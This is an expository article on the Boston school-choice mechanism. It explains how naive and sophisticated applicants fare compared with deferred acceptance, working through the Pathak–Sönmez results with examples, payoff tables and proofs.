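# Naive and Sophisticated Applicants under the Boston Mechanism

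## How the Boston mechanism works and what the two kinds of applicant do

The Boston mechanism, which economists also call Immediate Acceptance, assigns children to public schools in districts where families may apply to several schools and the popular ones have too few seats. Each family submits a ranked list of schools. The district gives each school's seats to the children who ranked it first, then gives any remaining seats to those who ranked it second, then third, and so on. Each assignment is final. Boston used the mechanism until 2005, when it switched to another. Tayfun Sönmez, an economist who campaigned for that change, lists Cambridge, Charlotte, Denver, Minneapolis, Seattle and the Tampa–St. Petersburg area among the other American districts that have used it in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024).

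A well-known weakness of the procedure is that a child can lose a seat by listing schools in her true order of preference. Some families see this and adjust their lists, and others do not. Whether the families who adjust gain, and whether the others lose, depends on how schools rank their applicants and on what families know about one another.

### Students, seats and priorities

*School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) set out the problem in the form that economists still use. Each school has a fixed number of seats, and each student has a preference order over the schools, with no ties. Each school also has a priority order over the students, which decides who gets in when too many apply on equal terms. The district or the law sets this order, usually from facts such as where the family lives, and it does not represent the school's opinion of a child.

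Boston sorted the applicants to each school into four priority groups. Children who had a sibling at the school and lived within walking distance came first, then other children with a sibling there, then other children within walking distance, then everybody else. A lottery ordered the children within each group.

Priorities are strict when they put all applicants in a single order without ties, and coarse when they leave many applicants in the same class and a lottery must separate them. Boston's four classes are coarse. The lottery then gives every school a strict order, so families' behaviour depends on whether they know the result of the draw when they write their lists. If they know it, and know the other lists too, they can work out exactly where any list would lead. If they do not, each list gives them only a set of chances, and the strength of their preferences matters. A family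 that values its first choice at 4 and its second at 3 should prefer a certain seat at the second to an even chance of the first with nothing to fall back on. That gamble has an expected utility of 2, which is its average value when each result is weighted by its probability. A family that values the second school at only 1 should take the gamble.

Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018) note in *Playing on a Level Field* that strict priorities are often an unrealistic assumption. The first example below still uses strict priorities because they make it much easier to follow.

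### The same case under two mechanisms

Three students, i1, i2 and i3, apply to three schools, a, b and c, with one seat each. All three students list the schools in their true order of preference. This example comes from *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez 2008), which began the debate over strategic and honest applicants.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers | a | b | c |
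| i2 prefers | a | b | c |
| i3 prefers | b | a | c |
| Priority at a | i1 | i2 | i3 |
| Priority at b | i2 | i1 | i3 |
| Priority at c | i1 | i2 | i3 |

Under the Boston mechanism, round 1 uses only first choices. Both i1 and i2 listed a first, and i1 gets the seat permanently because i1 has higher priority there. Only i3 listed b first, so she gets b permanently, even though she has the lowest priority of the three at that school. Round 2 uses the second choices of the remaining applicants. Only i2 remains, and her second choice, b, is full. In round 3 she gets c, her last choice.

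No student had higher priority at school b than i2, but she did not get the seat because it had already gone to a student who ranked b one place higher. Under the Boston mechanism, priority counts only among students who rank a school in the same position. A 2003 news story, which Sönmez quotes, warned parents that if their child misses her first choice, she will "fall in line behind everyone who wanted your second choice" as their first choice.

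Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, also begins with each student applying to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Every rejected student then applies to the next school on her list. That school compares the new applicants with the students it already holds by priority alone, regardless of where they listed it. It again keeps those with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest, who may include students it held earlier. The process stops when a step brings no rejections, which must eventually happen because each rejection uses up one entry on a student's list.

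In step 1 of the example, a holds i1 and rejects i2, while b holds i3. In step 2, i2 applies to b, which takes her and rejects i3 because i2 has higher priority there. In step 3, i3 applies to a, which rejects her because i1 has higher priority. In step 4, i3 applies to c, which has a free seat. The final result is a for i1, b for i2 and c for i3.

i1 gets the same seat under both mechanisms, while i2 and i3 swap seats. i3 gets her first choice under the Boston mechanism and her last under deferred acceptance, while i2 gets her last choice under the Boston mechanism and her second under deferred acceptance. All three report their true preferences, so the Boston mechanism here helps one truthful applicant and harms another.

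People who run such systems can miss the difference. Seattle changed from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 1999. Two years later, the president of its school board said in a court deposition that under the new rule, a student who missed her first choice would be considered for her second "with all the other second choices together". As Sönmez points out, this leaves out the students who ranked that school first, with whom she also competes on equal terms under deferred acceptance.

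### Why an honest list is safe under deferred acceptance

If i1 and i3 submit their true lists and i2 ranks the schools in each of the six possible orders, the two procedures assign her the following schools.

| List that i2 submits | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (her true order) | c | b |
| a, c, b | c | c |
| b, a, c | b | b |
| b, c, a | b | b |
| c, a, b | c | c |
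| c, b, a | c | c |

Under deferred acceptance, i2 can get into b or c whatever list she submits, and she is assigned to whichever she ranks higher. She cannot get into a, because i1 wants it and has priority there. Her list only determines which of the other two schools she gets, so she does best by ranking them truthfully. Under the Boston mechanism, she can get into b only if she ranks it first, so she gives up b if she ranks a first in the slim hope of getting it.

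The result for deferred acceptance holds in general. The other students' lists and the priorities determine which schools a student could get, and ranking truthfully gets her the one she most prefers among them. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez credit the proof to Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981 and to Alvin Roth in 1982. Deferred acceptance is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that no applicant can do better than by ranking truthfully, whatever the others submit. An untrue list may do equally well, as b, a, c does in the table. To choose her best list, a student doesn't need to know what others want, how popular a school is or what her lottery number will be.

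### Stable matchings

Economists judge assignments like these two by whether they are stable. An assignment is stable if nobody would rather be unassigned and nobody prefers a school that has a free seat or that admitted someone with lower priority. The Boston outcome above is not stable, because i2 would rather be at b, and b admitted i3, who has lower priority there. This is called justified envy. The deferred acceptance outcome is stable. i3 envies both other students, but each has higher priority than i3 at the school that admitted them.

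Deferred acceptance always ends in a stable matching. If a student prefers some school to the one she is assigned, she must have applied there earlier, and the school must have rejected her in favour of applicants with higher priority. From then on, the school replaces the students it holds only with students of higher priority, so everyone it finally admits has higher priority than she does.

There can be several stable matchings. Gale and Shapley showed that one of them is at least as good for every student as any of the others, and that deferred acceptance selects it. One outcome Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome dominates it. If the lists are true, the Boston mechanism always produces an efficient outcome, and in this example deferred acceptance does too. i1 has her first choice,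 a, so any change that does not hurt her leaves her there. That leaves b and c for i2 and i3, who both prefer b, so neither can move up unless the other moves down. Since both results are efficient, the choice between them is only about who gets which school.

How much stability should matter depends on where the priorities come from. Sönmez first worked on Turkish college admissions, where priorities came from a national exam that students had prepared for as hard as for school itself. He thought strictly enforcing priorities made sense there, but much less sense when they rest on a home address or a lottery.

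### Two kinds of applicant

Under a mechanism that is not strategy-proof, choosing a list is a move in a game, because the result depends on what others submit. Pathak and Sönmez divide the players into two types. A naive applicant, called "sincere" in the 2008 article, has only one available strategy, which is to list schools in her true order. A sophisticated applicant may submit any list, and submits a best response, meaning a list that serves her at least as well as any other, given everyone else's lists. A Nash equilibrium is a set of lists from which no sophisticated applicant gains by changing only her own. The condition leaves out naive applicants because they cannot change their lists.

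If i2 is sophisticated and the others are naive, the table shows that her best responses are the two lists that begin with b, so submitting either one gives an equilibrium. She and i3 both apply to b in round 1, and she gets in because she has higher priority. i3 is rejected and, since a is also full, goes to c. The result is the same stable matching that deferred acceptance gave.

In practice, families who strategise use rougher methods. Before the 2005 change, about 180 well-informed Boston parents belonged to the West Zone Parents Group, which met ahead of each admissions season to discuss applications. Pathak and Sönmez found two rules of thumb in its minutes. A family could give its first choice to an undersubscribed school it liked, or it could rank a popular school first and a less popular one second for safety. The second rule would not have helped i2, because she would have listed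 a and then c and been assigned to c.

A best response requires much more knowledge than that. In the full theory, each sophisticated applicant knows the preferences and priorities of all the others. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, call this version of Nash equilibrium very restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice. It still gives exact results, which are a useful starting point as long as one remembers this assumption.

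The word "naive" describes an applicant's behaviour, not her intelligence. i1 lists her schools truthfully, but given the other two lists that is also her best strategy, so nobody could tell from her list which type she is. Babaioff and colleagues note that a family may also rank truthfully because it has a better alternative outside the system. For example, a family with a place at a private school can risk gambling on the most popular public one. Evidence about who is naive has to come from lists that clearly left the people who submitted them worse off, and even those lists are evidence only of behaviour.

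### Three questions in one

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from papers answering different versions of the question "Does sophistication give an advantage?"

The simplest version keeps the Boston mechanism in place and asks whether an applicant would do better there as a sophisticated applicant than as a naive one. The difference is her relative gain from being sophisticated. A second version compares mechanisms. An applicant's absolute gain is her expected utility in equilibrium under the Boston mechanism minus her expected utility under deferred acceptance, where everyone ranks truthfully. Write S for what she gets under the Boston mechanism as a sophisticated applicant, N for what she gets there as a naive one, and D for what she gets under deferred acceptance. D is the same for both types, because under deferred acceptance the sophisticated have nothing to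 exploit. Her absolute gain is S − D or N − D, depending on her type. The relative gain is the difference between those two, and D cancels:

(S − D) − (N − D) = S − N.

Suppose a first choice is worth 2 to each student in the example, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. For i2, with the other two naive, N is 0, S is 1 and D is 1. Her relative gain from sophistication, S − N, is 1, so she has good reason to learn how the mechanism works. Her absolute gain, S − D, is 0. Strategising only gets her the seat that deferred acceptance would have given her for a truthful list, so she has no reason to defend the Boston mechanism when the city proposes to replace it.

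When i2 becomes sophisticated, she rises from c to b and i3, who is naive, falls from b to c. Here the naive applicant is the only one who loses, but in other cases the loser could be another sophisticated applicant. Where a lottery decides admission, an applicant who avoids a crowded school improves the odds of everyone who still applies there, including naive applicants who listed it first because they liked it best.

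Economists have given three main answers to how naive and sophisticated applicants fare, each for a different setting. Pathak and Sönmez proved that with strict priorities naive applicants in effect lose priority to sophisticated ones, and that in the equilibrium best for students every sophisticated applicant does at least as well as she would under deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2011), in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, found that when all students prefer the schools in the same order and the schools have no priorities, the Boston mechanism may benefit applicants who do not strategise well. Babaioff and colleagues showed that with coarse priorities an applicant can do better as a naive applicant than as a sophisticated one, if the strategists around her know she will rank truthfully and avoid competing with her.

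## Naive applicants lose priority to sophisticated ones

Pathak and Sönmez built their result on an earlier theorem about a district where every applicant is sophisticated. Ergin and Sönmez (2003) proved it in *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, a draft of the article they published in 2006 as *Games of School Choice under the Boston Mechanism*. They assumed that priorities are strict and that all applicants know one another's preferences and priorities. In such a district, the Nash equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the matchings that are stable for the applicants' true preferences.

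An unstable outcome gives at least one applicant a reason to change her list, and she will do so in a district where everyone is strategic. Unstable outcomes therefore don't persist there, even though the Boston mechanism easily produces them when everyone lists truthfully.

### When every applicant is sophisticated

The proof has two steps, which the later results reuse. A student has a claim on a school if she prefers it to the one she got and it either has a free seat or admitted someone with lower priority. In a stable matching, no student has a claim on any school.

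Suppose some set of lists leaves a student with a claim on school s. She cannot have listed s first, because s would then have admitted her in round 1. If she moves s to the top of her list while the others keep theirs, then in round 1 s either has a spare seat or is full of students who listed it first, at least one of whom has lower priority than she does. She gets in either way, so the original lists were not an equilibrium.

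Conversely, every stable matching is an equilibrium outcome. Suppose each student ranks first the school she is assigned in that matching. Each student is then admitted to her assigned school in round 1. Any school she would prefer is full of students who ranked it first and have higher priority there, so she can't get in by changing her list.

Ergin and Sönmez illustrate the theorem with three sophisticated students and three schools with one seat each.

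| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers | a | b | c |
| i2 prefers | b | a | c |
| i3 prefers | a | b | c |
| Priority at a | i2 | i3 | i1 |
| Priority at b | i1 | i2 | i3 |
| Priority at c | i3 | i1 | i2 |

If all three list truthfully, i3 beats i1 to a, i2 gets b, and i1 gets c. But i1 has the highest priority at b, so she does better by listing b first, which takes i2's seat. i2 has the highest priority at a, so she then does better by listing a first, which takes i3's seat. Now i1 is at b, i2 is at a and i3 is at c, and no student can do better by changing her list. This is the only stable matching, and every equilibrium leads to it.

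i1 and i2 would both like to swap seats. They cannot, because i3 has higher priority at a than i1 and would take the seat herself. So although the Boston mechanism is always efficient for the lists that students submit, its equilibrium outcome here is inefficient for the preferences they actually have.

In the equilibrium the proof constructs, every student gets the school she listed first. Here two of the three students get their true second choice and one gets her last, yet the district could report that 100 percent of applicants got their first choice. Ergin and Sönmez used this to criticise a statistic that districts and researchers liked to cite. In 1991, 74 percent of Boston's sixth graders got the school they listed first, and in 1993–94 more than 80 percent of Minneapolis students did. A study of Minneapolis took its figure as a sign that families there wanted quite different schools,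 but it could equally be a sign that they had learned which schools to avoid listing first.

Deferred acceptance selects the stable matching that is best for every student, so the theorem also means that no one in an all-sophisticated district would lose by switching to it. This argument fails when some applicants are naive.

### Two strategists and one naive applicant

Pathak and Sönmez show the difference with a new example. Students i1 and i2 are sophisticated and i3 is naive. There are again three schools with one seat each. A student gets utility 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third.

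| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers (sophisticated) | b | a | c |
| i2 prefers (sophisticated) | b | c | a |
| i3 prefers (naive) | a | b | c |
| Priority at a | i2 | i1 | i3 |
| Priority at b | i3 | i2 | i1 |
| Priority at c | i2 | i3 | i1 |

If everyone lists truthfully, i1 and i2 both apply to b, and i2 gets the seat because i2 has higher priority there. i3 is the only applicant to a and gets it. i1 is left with c, which is worth 0 to her. If she lists a first instead, she has higher priority than i3 and gets a seat worth 1. i3 then applies to b in round 2, finds it full, and ends up at c. Truthful listing is therefore not an equilibrium.

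Each sophisticated student can submit any one of six lists, which makes 36 combinations, but the result depends only on which schools i1 and i2 list first. Each cell of the table covers four combinations and gives the payoffs to i1, i2 and i3 in that order.

| | i2 lists a first | i2 lists b first | i2 lists c first |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 lists a first | 0, 0, 1 | **1, 2, 0** | 1, 1, 1 |
| i1 lists b first | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 |
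| i1 lists c first | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 |

The bold cell contains all four equilibria, which assign i1 to a, i2 to b and i3 to c. There, i2 has her favourite school. i1 would prefer b but cannot get it, because i2 lists it first and has priority over i1 there. In every other cell, i1 or i2 can gain by changing her list.

i3 has a claim on b under this outcome. She prefers b to c, and she has the highest priority of all three students at b. The outcome is unstable, which could not happen if all three students were sophisticated. The only stable matching puts i1 at a, i2 at c and i3 at b, with payoffs of 1 each. i1 and i2 can produce it by listing a and c first, as the top right cell shows, but i2 then gains by switching to b. If i3 listed b first, she would keep i2 out. Being naive, she lists a first, and b is full by the time she applies there.

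### The augmented economy

The equilibrium outcome in this example is unstable under the actual priorities but stable under a different set. Pathak and Sönmez found a rule for constructing that second set in any market with strict priorities. They call the market with the new priorities the augmented economy. Students' preferences and the number of seats stay the same.

The new priority order at a school sorts students into classes. The top class contains all sophisticated students, regardless of their preferences, and the naive students who rank the school first. The second class contains the naive students who rank it second, the third class contains those who rank it third, and so on. Students in a higher class have priority over those in a lower one, and students within a class keep their original priority order at the school.

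*First-Choice Maximal and First-Choice Stable School Choice Mechanisms* (Dur, Mennle and Seuken, 2018) relates each part of this construction to a feature of the Boston mechanism. A student who listed a school higher keeps her seat even if a later applicant has better priority, so naive students who rank a school higher go into a higher class. A sophisticated student can list any school first, so she belongs in the top class at every school. The mechanism uses original priority to choose among students who listed a school in the same place, so priority still decides the order within a class.

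In the example only i3 is naive, so only she can move down.

| School | Original priority | i3's ranking of the school | Augmented priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | i2, i1, i3 | First | i2, i1, i3 |
| b | i3, i2, i1 | Second | i2, i1, i3 |
| c | i2, i3, i1 | Third | i2, i1, i3 |

All three schools now have the same order, which makes the stable matching easy to find. i2 has top priority everywhere and must get her favourite, b. i1 comes next and gets a, the better of the two remaining schools for her. i3 gets c. This is the equilibrium outcome from the payoff table. (When the 2008 article returns to the example, it prints the original order at c as i1, i3, i2. The payoffs fit only the order used here, but the equilibrium outcome is the same with either.)

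Proposition 1 in the article states that, with strict priorities and any mixture of the two types, the Nash equilibrium outcomes under the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable matchings of the augmented economy. If everyone is sophisticated, all students are in the top class at every school, the augmented priorities are the original ones, and the proposition becomes Ergin and Sönmez's theorem. If everyone is naive, nobody has a choice to make, and the augmented economy has a single stable matching, the one the mechanism produces from the true lists.

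### Why the equilibria are the stable matchings of the augmented economy

Let M be a matching that is stable in the augmented economy. Each sophisticated student ranks her school under M first, or lists no school if M leaves her unassigned. The naive students rank schools truthfully. We need to check that the Boston mechanism produces M from these lists, and that no sophisticated student can gain by changing her list.

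Consider the students who list some school s first in round 1. Any who don't have a seat there under M must be naive, because every sophisticated student listed her own school under M. These naive students prefer s to their assignment under M, so, since M is stable, s must be full under M with students ahead of them in the augmented order. The naive students rank s first, so they are in its top class, and so is everyone ahead of them. Everyone whom M places at s therefore listed it first and has higher original priority than these naive students, so the students M places at s take all its seats in round 1. If instead everyone who listed s first has a seat there under M, there is room for them all. So round 1 gives a seat to exactly those students who get their listed first choice under M.

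Only naive students are left for round 2. Suppose one of them applies to s but does not have a seat there under M. Because M is stable, s is again full under M with students ahead of her in the augmented order. Some of these students are in the top class and got their seats in round 1. The rest are naive students who also rank s second and have higher original priority, and they take the remaining seats in round 2. The same argument works for each later round, so the mechanism produces M.

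No sophisticated student can do better by changing her list. Suppose she prefers s to her school under M. Then s is full of students who come ahead of her in the augmented order. She is in the top class at every school, so these students must be in the top class at s. They therefore all listed s first and have higher original priority there than she does, and they would take every seat even if she listed s first. The lists are therefore an equilibrium, and M is its outcome.

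For the converse, suppose that some set of lists, truthful for the naive students, leads to an outcome in which a student has a claim on s under the augmented priorities. She cannot be naive, because a naive student who prefers s to the school she got must have applied to s and been rejected. The seats at s went to students who listed it higher than she did, or who listed it in the same place and had higher priority. All of those students come ahead of her in the augmented order, so she has no claim.

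The student with the claim is therefore sophisticated, and she can act on it by listing s first. If s has a free seat, or admitted anyone after round 1, it had room to spare in round 1 and will take her. Otherwise everyone at s listed it first, and so everyone there is in the top class, as she is. Since the augmented order follows the original one within a class, the student over whom she has a claim also has lower original priority, and she can take a seat at s. The lists were not an equilibrium. (The one remaining way for an outcome to be unstable is that a sophisticated student would rather have no school than the one she got, and she can fix that by leaving it off her list.)

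By Proposition 1, known results about stable matchings also apply to the equilibria. Every market has a stable matching, so the Boston mechanism always has an equilibrium when priorities are strict. One equilibrium is at least as good as any other for every student, including naive ones. Deferred acceptance on the augmented economy finds this equilibrium.

### A naive applicant gets the same school in every equilibrium

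There can be several equilibria because priorities can conflict with preferences. Suppose two sophisticated students, i1 and i2, apply to two schools with one seat each. i1 prefers a and i2 prefers b, but i2 has priority at a and i1 has priority at b. In one equilibrium, both list truthfully and get their favourite school. In another, i1 lists b first and i2 lists a first, so each gets her second choice. Neither can gain by listing her favourite first, because the other has listed it first and has priority there.

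If i1 is naive instead, she always lists a first, so i2 can safely list b first, and the bad equilibrium disappears. In the augmented economy, i1 drops below i2 in the priority order at b, which removes the conflict.

Proposition 2 generalises this by showing that a naive student gets the same school in every equilibrium. Pathak and Sönmez prove it by contradiction. Suppose a naive student, n1, gets different schools in two equilibria. Both outcomes are stable in the augmented economy. By a standard result, giving every student the better of her two schools produces another stable matching, and so does giving every student the worse. Call these the good matching and the bad matching. Student n1 prefers her school in the good matching.

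Let s be n1's school in the bad matching. She prefers another school, so s is not her first choice. Alvin Roth proved that all stable matchings assign the same students and fill the same number of seats at each school. So if n1 does not have a seat at s in the good matching, some other student, n2, has a seat there in the good matching but not in the bad one. n2 prefers s to her school in the bad matching. Since the bad matching is stable, n1 must come ahead of n2 in the augmented order at s.

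This means that n2 is naive and ranks s no higher than n1 does. n1 is naive and does not rank s first, so every sophisticated student comes ahead of her at s, as does every naive student who ranks s higher than she does. n2 also likes her bad school less than s, so if s is second on n1's list, for example, n2's bad school is third or lower on hers.

Since n2 is naive and gets different schools in the two matchings, the same argument gives a third naive student, whose bad school is still further down her list, and so on. There are finitely many students, so this chain must eventually return to someone already in it. Her bad school would then have to be lower on her list than itself, which is impossible.

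As Pathak and Sönmez note, the proof works for any fixed lists the naive students submit, honest or not, as long as they do not adjust them to what others do. Both this result and Proposition 1 depend on strict priorities. Babaioff and colleagues showed that both can fail when a lottery breaks ties.

The choice of equilibrium can therefore affect only the strategists, and in practice it may hardly affect them either. Pathak and Sönmez used the lists that Boston families submitted in 2005–06 and 2006–07, after the city had adopted deferred acceptance and families had no reason to misreport. They labelled a random share of the students naive, constructed the augmented economy, and counted the students whose school differed between the best and the worst stable matching, repeating this 1,000 times for each share. The largest effect was in grade 6 in 2005–06, which had more than 3,200 students.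 An average of 0.38 students got different schools when 20 percent were naive, and 0.01 when 80 percent were. Pathak and Sönmez attribute the low numbers to the fact that living near a school or having a sibling there both gives a child priority and makes her family want that school, so priorities and preferences seldom conflict.

### What losing priority means

The district runs the same procedure on every list and has no way of knowing who is naive. Any student who lists a popular school second falls behind those who list it first. But a sophisticated student can list a school first when she needs the priority there, while a naive student lists it first only if it is her favorite.

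So a naive student loses no priority in the augmented order at her true first choice, because she is in the top class there and competes with everyone else on original priority. Dur and colleagues conclude that in equilibrium no student, naive or sophisticated, has a claim on her true first choice. A naive student can still lose that seat because others strategize. In the payoff example, i3 would have got a if everyone had listed truthfully, but she lost it to i1, whose true favourite was b. Since i1 had higher priority at a, i3 had no claim there. Her claim was on b, where she had the highest priority but i2 got the seat.

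At every other school, a naive student drops below all the sophisticated students in priority. This can hurt her at a given school only if a sophisticated student who wants that school originally had lower priority there than she did.

Naive students can also gain priority over one another. In the example that opened the previous section, with all three students naive, i3 moves from last place to first in the augmented order at b, ahead of i2, because only i3 ranked b first. A naive student with low priority at her favorite school can therefore do well under the Boston mechanism, at the expense of other naive students who rank that school lower.

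In a court case that Ergin and Sönmez quote, a Boston boy applied to five kindergarten programmes in 1996 and got into none of them. According to the court's account, students who had listed his third, fourth and fifth choices first took all the seats still available there. Nobody can tell from such a record which of those students liked the schools best and which listed them because they looked safe. The result for the boy was the same either way, because both kinds of student had top priority at schools where he did not.

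Dur and colleagues extended Proposition 1 to every mechanism that gives as many students as possible their listed first choice and respects priority among those who list a school first. These include a version of the Boston mechanism in which rejected students skip schools that are already full, and the procedures that some Chinese provinces have used for college admissions. The extension covers only the assignments of sophisticated students, because the assignments of naive students who miss their first choice depend on how a mechanism handles second and third choices. Sophisticated students can always get their equilibrium school by listing it first, so those rules don't affect them.

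### How families could arrive at an equilibrium

In the augmented economy a sophisticated student has top standing at every school, but in reality she can rank only one school first, and she benefits from that standing only if she knows which one to choose. The assumption that students know one another's preferences therefore matters most here. Jaramillo, Kayı and Klijn (2017), in *Nash Implementation of Stable Matchings through Rank-Priority Mechanisms*, recall that Ergin and Sönmez found unstable equilibrium outcomes when students know the priorities and the number of seats but are unsure of one another's preferences.

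Çelebi (2024), in *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism*, asked whether families could reach the equilibrium with much less information if the district runs the mechanism every year. In his model each student has a score at each school, which determines her priority, and the district publishes the lowest score admitted to each school in round 1. In the first year everyone lists truthfully. After that, each sophisticated student puts first her favorite school among those where her score would have been high enough the year before, while naive students keep listing truthfully. Çelebi proved that the outcome reaches the best equilibrium of the augmented economy after finitely many years and stays there.

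In Pathak and Sönmez's example, this happens in the second year, and no applicant needs to know the others' preferences. In the first year, b admits i2 and a admits i3. i1 then sees that her score is too low for b but higher than i3's at a, so she lists a first. i2 repeats her list and i3 lists a first as always, so i1 is assigned to a, i2 to b and i3 to c.

The model holds students' preferences and scores fixed from year to year. This is a strong assumption about a real district, although Çelebi shows that the result carries over approximately to large markets that draw new students each year from the same population. Families' initial beliefs matter more, because families who start out too pessimistic about their chances may never reach an equilibrium. In Çelebi's example, three sophisticated students each have a different favourite school, so truthful lists would give all of them their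 first choice. But one starts out believing that she cannot get into her favourite, and lists her second choice first. She takes that seat from the student whose favourite it is. The next year, that student believes the school is out of reach and tries another. The displacement continues from student to student without end, and each year one gets her first choice, one her second and one her third.

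## Who gains from the mechanism and who gains by becoming sophisticated

The best equilibrium under the Boston mechanism is the matching that deferred acceptance produces from the augmented priorities. Comparing the two mechanisms therefore means comparing the results of deferred acceptance under two sets of priorities. Pathak and Sönmez use this to work out who gains from the Boston mechanism and what happens when a naive applicant becomes sophisticated.

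### Sophisticated applicants do at least as well as under deferred acceptance

Proposition 3 in the 2008 article states that in the best equilibrium every sophisticated student gets a school she likes at least as much as the one she would get under deferred acceptance, so her absolute gain, S − D, is never negative.

In the example with two strategists and one naive student, a strategist gains because the naive student loses her priority at b. Under deferred acceptance with the original priorities, i1 and i2 apply to b, which keeps i2, while i3 applies to a. i1 then applies to a and displaces i3, who applies to b. She has the highest priority there, so b rejects i2, who ends up at c. With the augmented priorities, the steps are the same until i3 applies to b, where she now has the lowest priority. So b keeps i2, and i3 goes to c. This raises i2's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers i3's from 1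 to 0, while i1 gets 1 in both cases.

The claim that students who move up in priority do better needs proof, because several students move up at once and the naive students also change places with one another. A rejected student applies to another school, where she may push out somebody else, so a change between two naive students could in principle affect a sophisticated one through a chain of rejections. Pathak and Sönmez rule this out with a lemma.

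Lemma 1 gives two conditions under which a change of priorities leaves no member of a group of students worse off under deferred acceptance. First, at each school, the new priorities must place the group's members and the students who rank that school first ahead of everyone else. Second, none of these students may fall behind anyone she was ahead of before. The augmented priorities meet both conditions when the group consists of the sophisticated students.

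To prove it, suppose some members of the group do worse. With the new priorities, each one's old school must reject her. Let g be the first member this happens to, and let s be her old school. When s rejects g, it is full of students who are ahead of her in the new order. Since g used to have one of the seats, at least one of these students, t, did not have a seat at s before.

The change of priorities cannot have put t ahead of g, so t was already ahead of her. If t had applied to s under the old priorities, s would have preferred t to g. So t must never have applied, which means she got a school she likes better than s. Since s is not t's first choice, t can be ahead of g at s only if t belongs to the group. But t has now applied to s, so her old school must already have rejected her, which contradicts the choice of g as the first member to lose her old school.

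The gain in the lemma can be zero, and it is zero for everyone when all students are sophisticated. A sophisticated student can be strictly better off under the Boston mechanism only if some students are naive.

### When the strategists end up in a worse equilibrium

Proposition 3 does not extend to every equilibrium. Pathak and Sönmez show this with the two students from the previous section who each have priority at the other's favourite school. In the worse of their two equilibria, each gets her second choice, while deferred acceptance would give each her favourite (a for i1 and b for i2).

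So the sophisticated applicants' advantage depends on their reaching a good equilibrium. Pathak and Sönmez replied that the equilibria hardly differ in practice. If everyone in Boston had been sophisticated, the main entry grade for elementary school would have had only one equilibrium outcome in each of 2005–06 and 2006–07, with more than 2,800 students each year. Grade 6 would have had two each year, differing for two students out of more than 3,200 in the first year and three out of more than 2,900 in the second. Their simulations with naive students, described in the previous section, gave similarly low numbers. They also cite a study of the American market for thoracic surgeons, in which Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson found one stable matching in three of the five years they examined and two in each of the others.

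This is good evidence that the choice between equilibria hardly matters, but only if families reach one. Çelebi's model of repeated play gives some support for assuming they do, since families who start out truthful reach the best equilibrium. He also proved that when all students are strategic and a single score decides their priority at every school, as in Turkish high school admissions, they reach the only stable matching whatever they believe at the start. Boston's priorities differ from school to school, so this result does not apply there.

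Adding two students to the two-student example shows that the strategists can also gain without anyone losing. Suppose i3 is naive and ranks the schools d, a, c, b, while i4 ranks d first and has the highest priority there. Each school has one seat. At a, i3 has lower priority than i2 but higher priority than i1, and she has the lowest priority at b. Under deferred acceptance, d rejects i3, who applies to a and pushes out i1. i1 goes to b and pushes out i2, who goes to a and pushes out i3. i3 ends up at c, so the only effect of her application to a is that i1 and i2 lose their favourite schools. Under the Boston mechanism, if everyone lists truthfully, a is already full when i3 applies there in round 2. She still goes to c, but i1 and i2 keep their favourite schools. Truthful listing is an equilibrium here, and it leaves two students better off than deferred acceptance and nobody worse off.

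### Becoming sophisticated

Proposition 4 describes what happens when one naive student becomes sophisticated while the Boston mechanism stays in place. In the best equilibrium after the change, that student does at least as well as in the best equilibrium before it, and the students who were already sophisticated do no better.

Suppose i3 becomes sophisticated in the example with two strategists. All three students are now strategic, so the only equilibrium outcome is the stable matching, with i1 at a, i2 at c and i3 at b. By listing b first, i3 rises from her last choice to her second. Student i2 falls from her first choice to her second, and i1 stays at a.

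Michel Balinski and Sönmez proved in 1999 that deferred acceptance never gives a student a worse school because her priority has risen. It follows that i3, or any other naive student in her position, cannot lose by becoming sophisticated. She moves up in the augmented order at every school except her first choice, where she was already in the top class, and the other students keep their order relative to one another.

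*Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) gives a short proof that a student is never worse off under deferred acceptance when her priorities rise. Suppose she gets school s with her old priorities and something worse after they rise. If she now listed s as her only school, the old matching would still be stable, because her priority at s is at least as high as before and the other students' priorities relative to one another are unchanged. Deferred acceptance selects the stable matching that is best for every student, so it would give her s. She would then gain by misreporting her preferences, which is impossible because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof.

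Lemma 1 shows why the students who were already sophisticated cannot gain when another student becomes sophisticated. If she went back to being naive, they would stay in the top class at every school, and she could only fall relative to them. This change meets the lemma's two conditions, so none of them would do worse. Therefore, none of them did better when she became sophisticated.

In Pathak and Sönmez's model, a strategist gains nothing by teaching a naive parent how the mechanism works, and may lose a seat. They suggested that groups such as the West Zone Parents Group may therefore exist to share information among people who already strategise and to coordinate their choices. The model gives strategists a motive to keep advice from others, but the article offers no evidence that the Boston parents did so for this reason.

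### What happens to the other naive applicants

Proposition 4 leaves out the students who remain naive. When another student becomes sophisticated, some of them can gain and others can lose. Suppose there are four schools, a, y, x and z, with one seat each. Student h is naive, ranks a first and has the highest priority there. The other three students are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
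|---|---|---|---|---|
| i prefers | a | y | x | z |
| j prefers (naive) | y | z | x | a |
| k prefers (naive) | a | y | x | z |

i has priority over j and k at y, and j comes before k there. At x the order is i, k, j.

If i is naive too, then in round 1 h gets a, and j gets y as its only applicant. In round 2, i and k apply to y, which is full. In round 3 they both apply to x, which takes i, and k goes to z. A sophisticated i knows that she can't get a, so she lists y first and gets it instead of j. Then j gets z in round 2, and k gets x in round 3 because i no longer applies there.

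| | School if i is naive | School if i is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| h | a | a |
| i | x | y |
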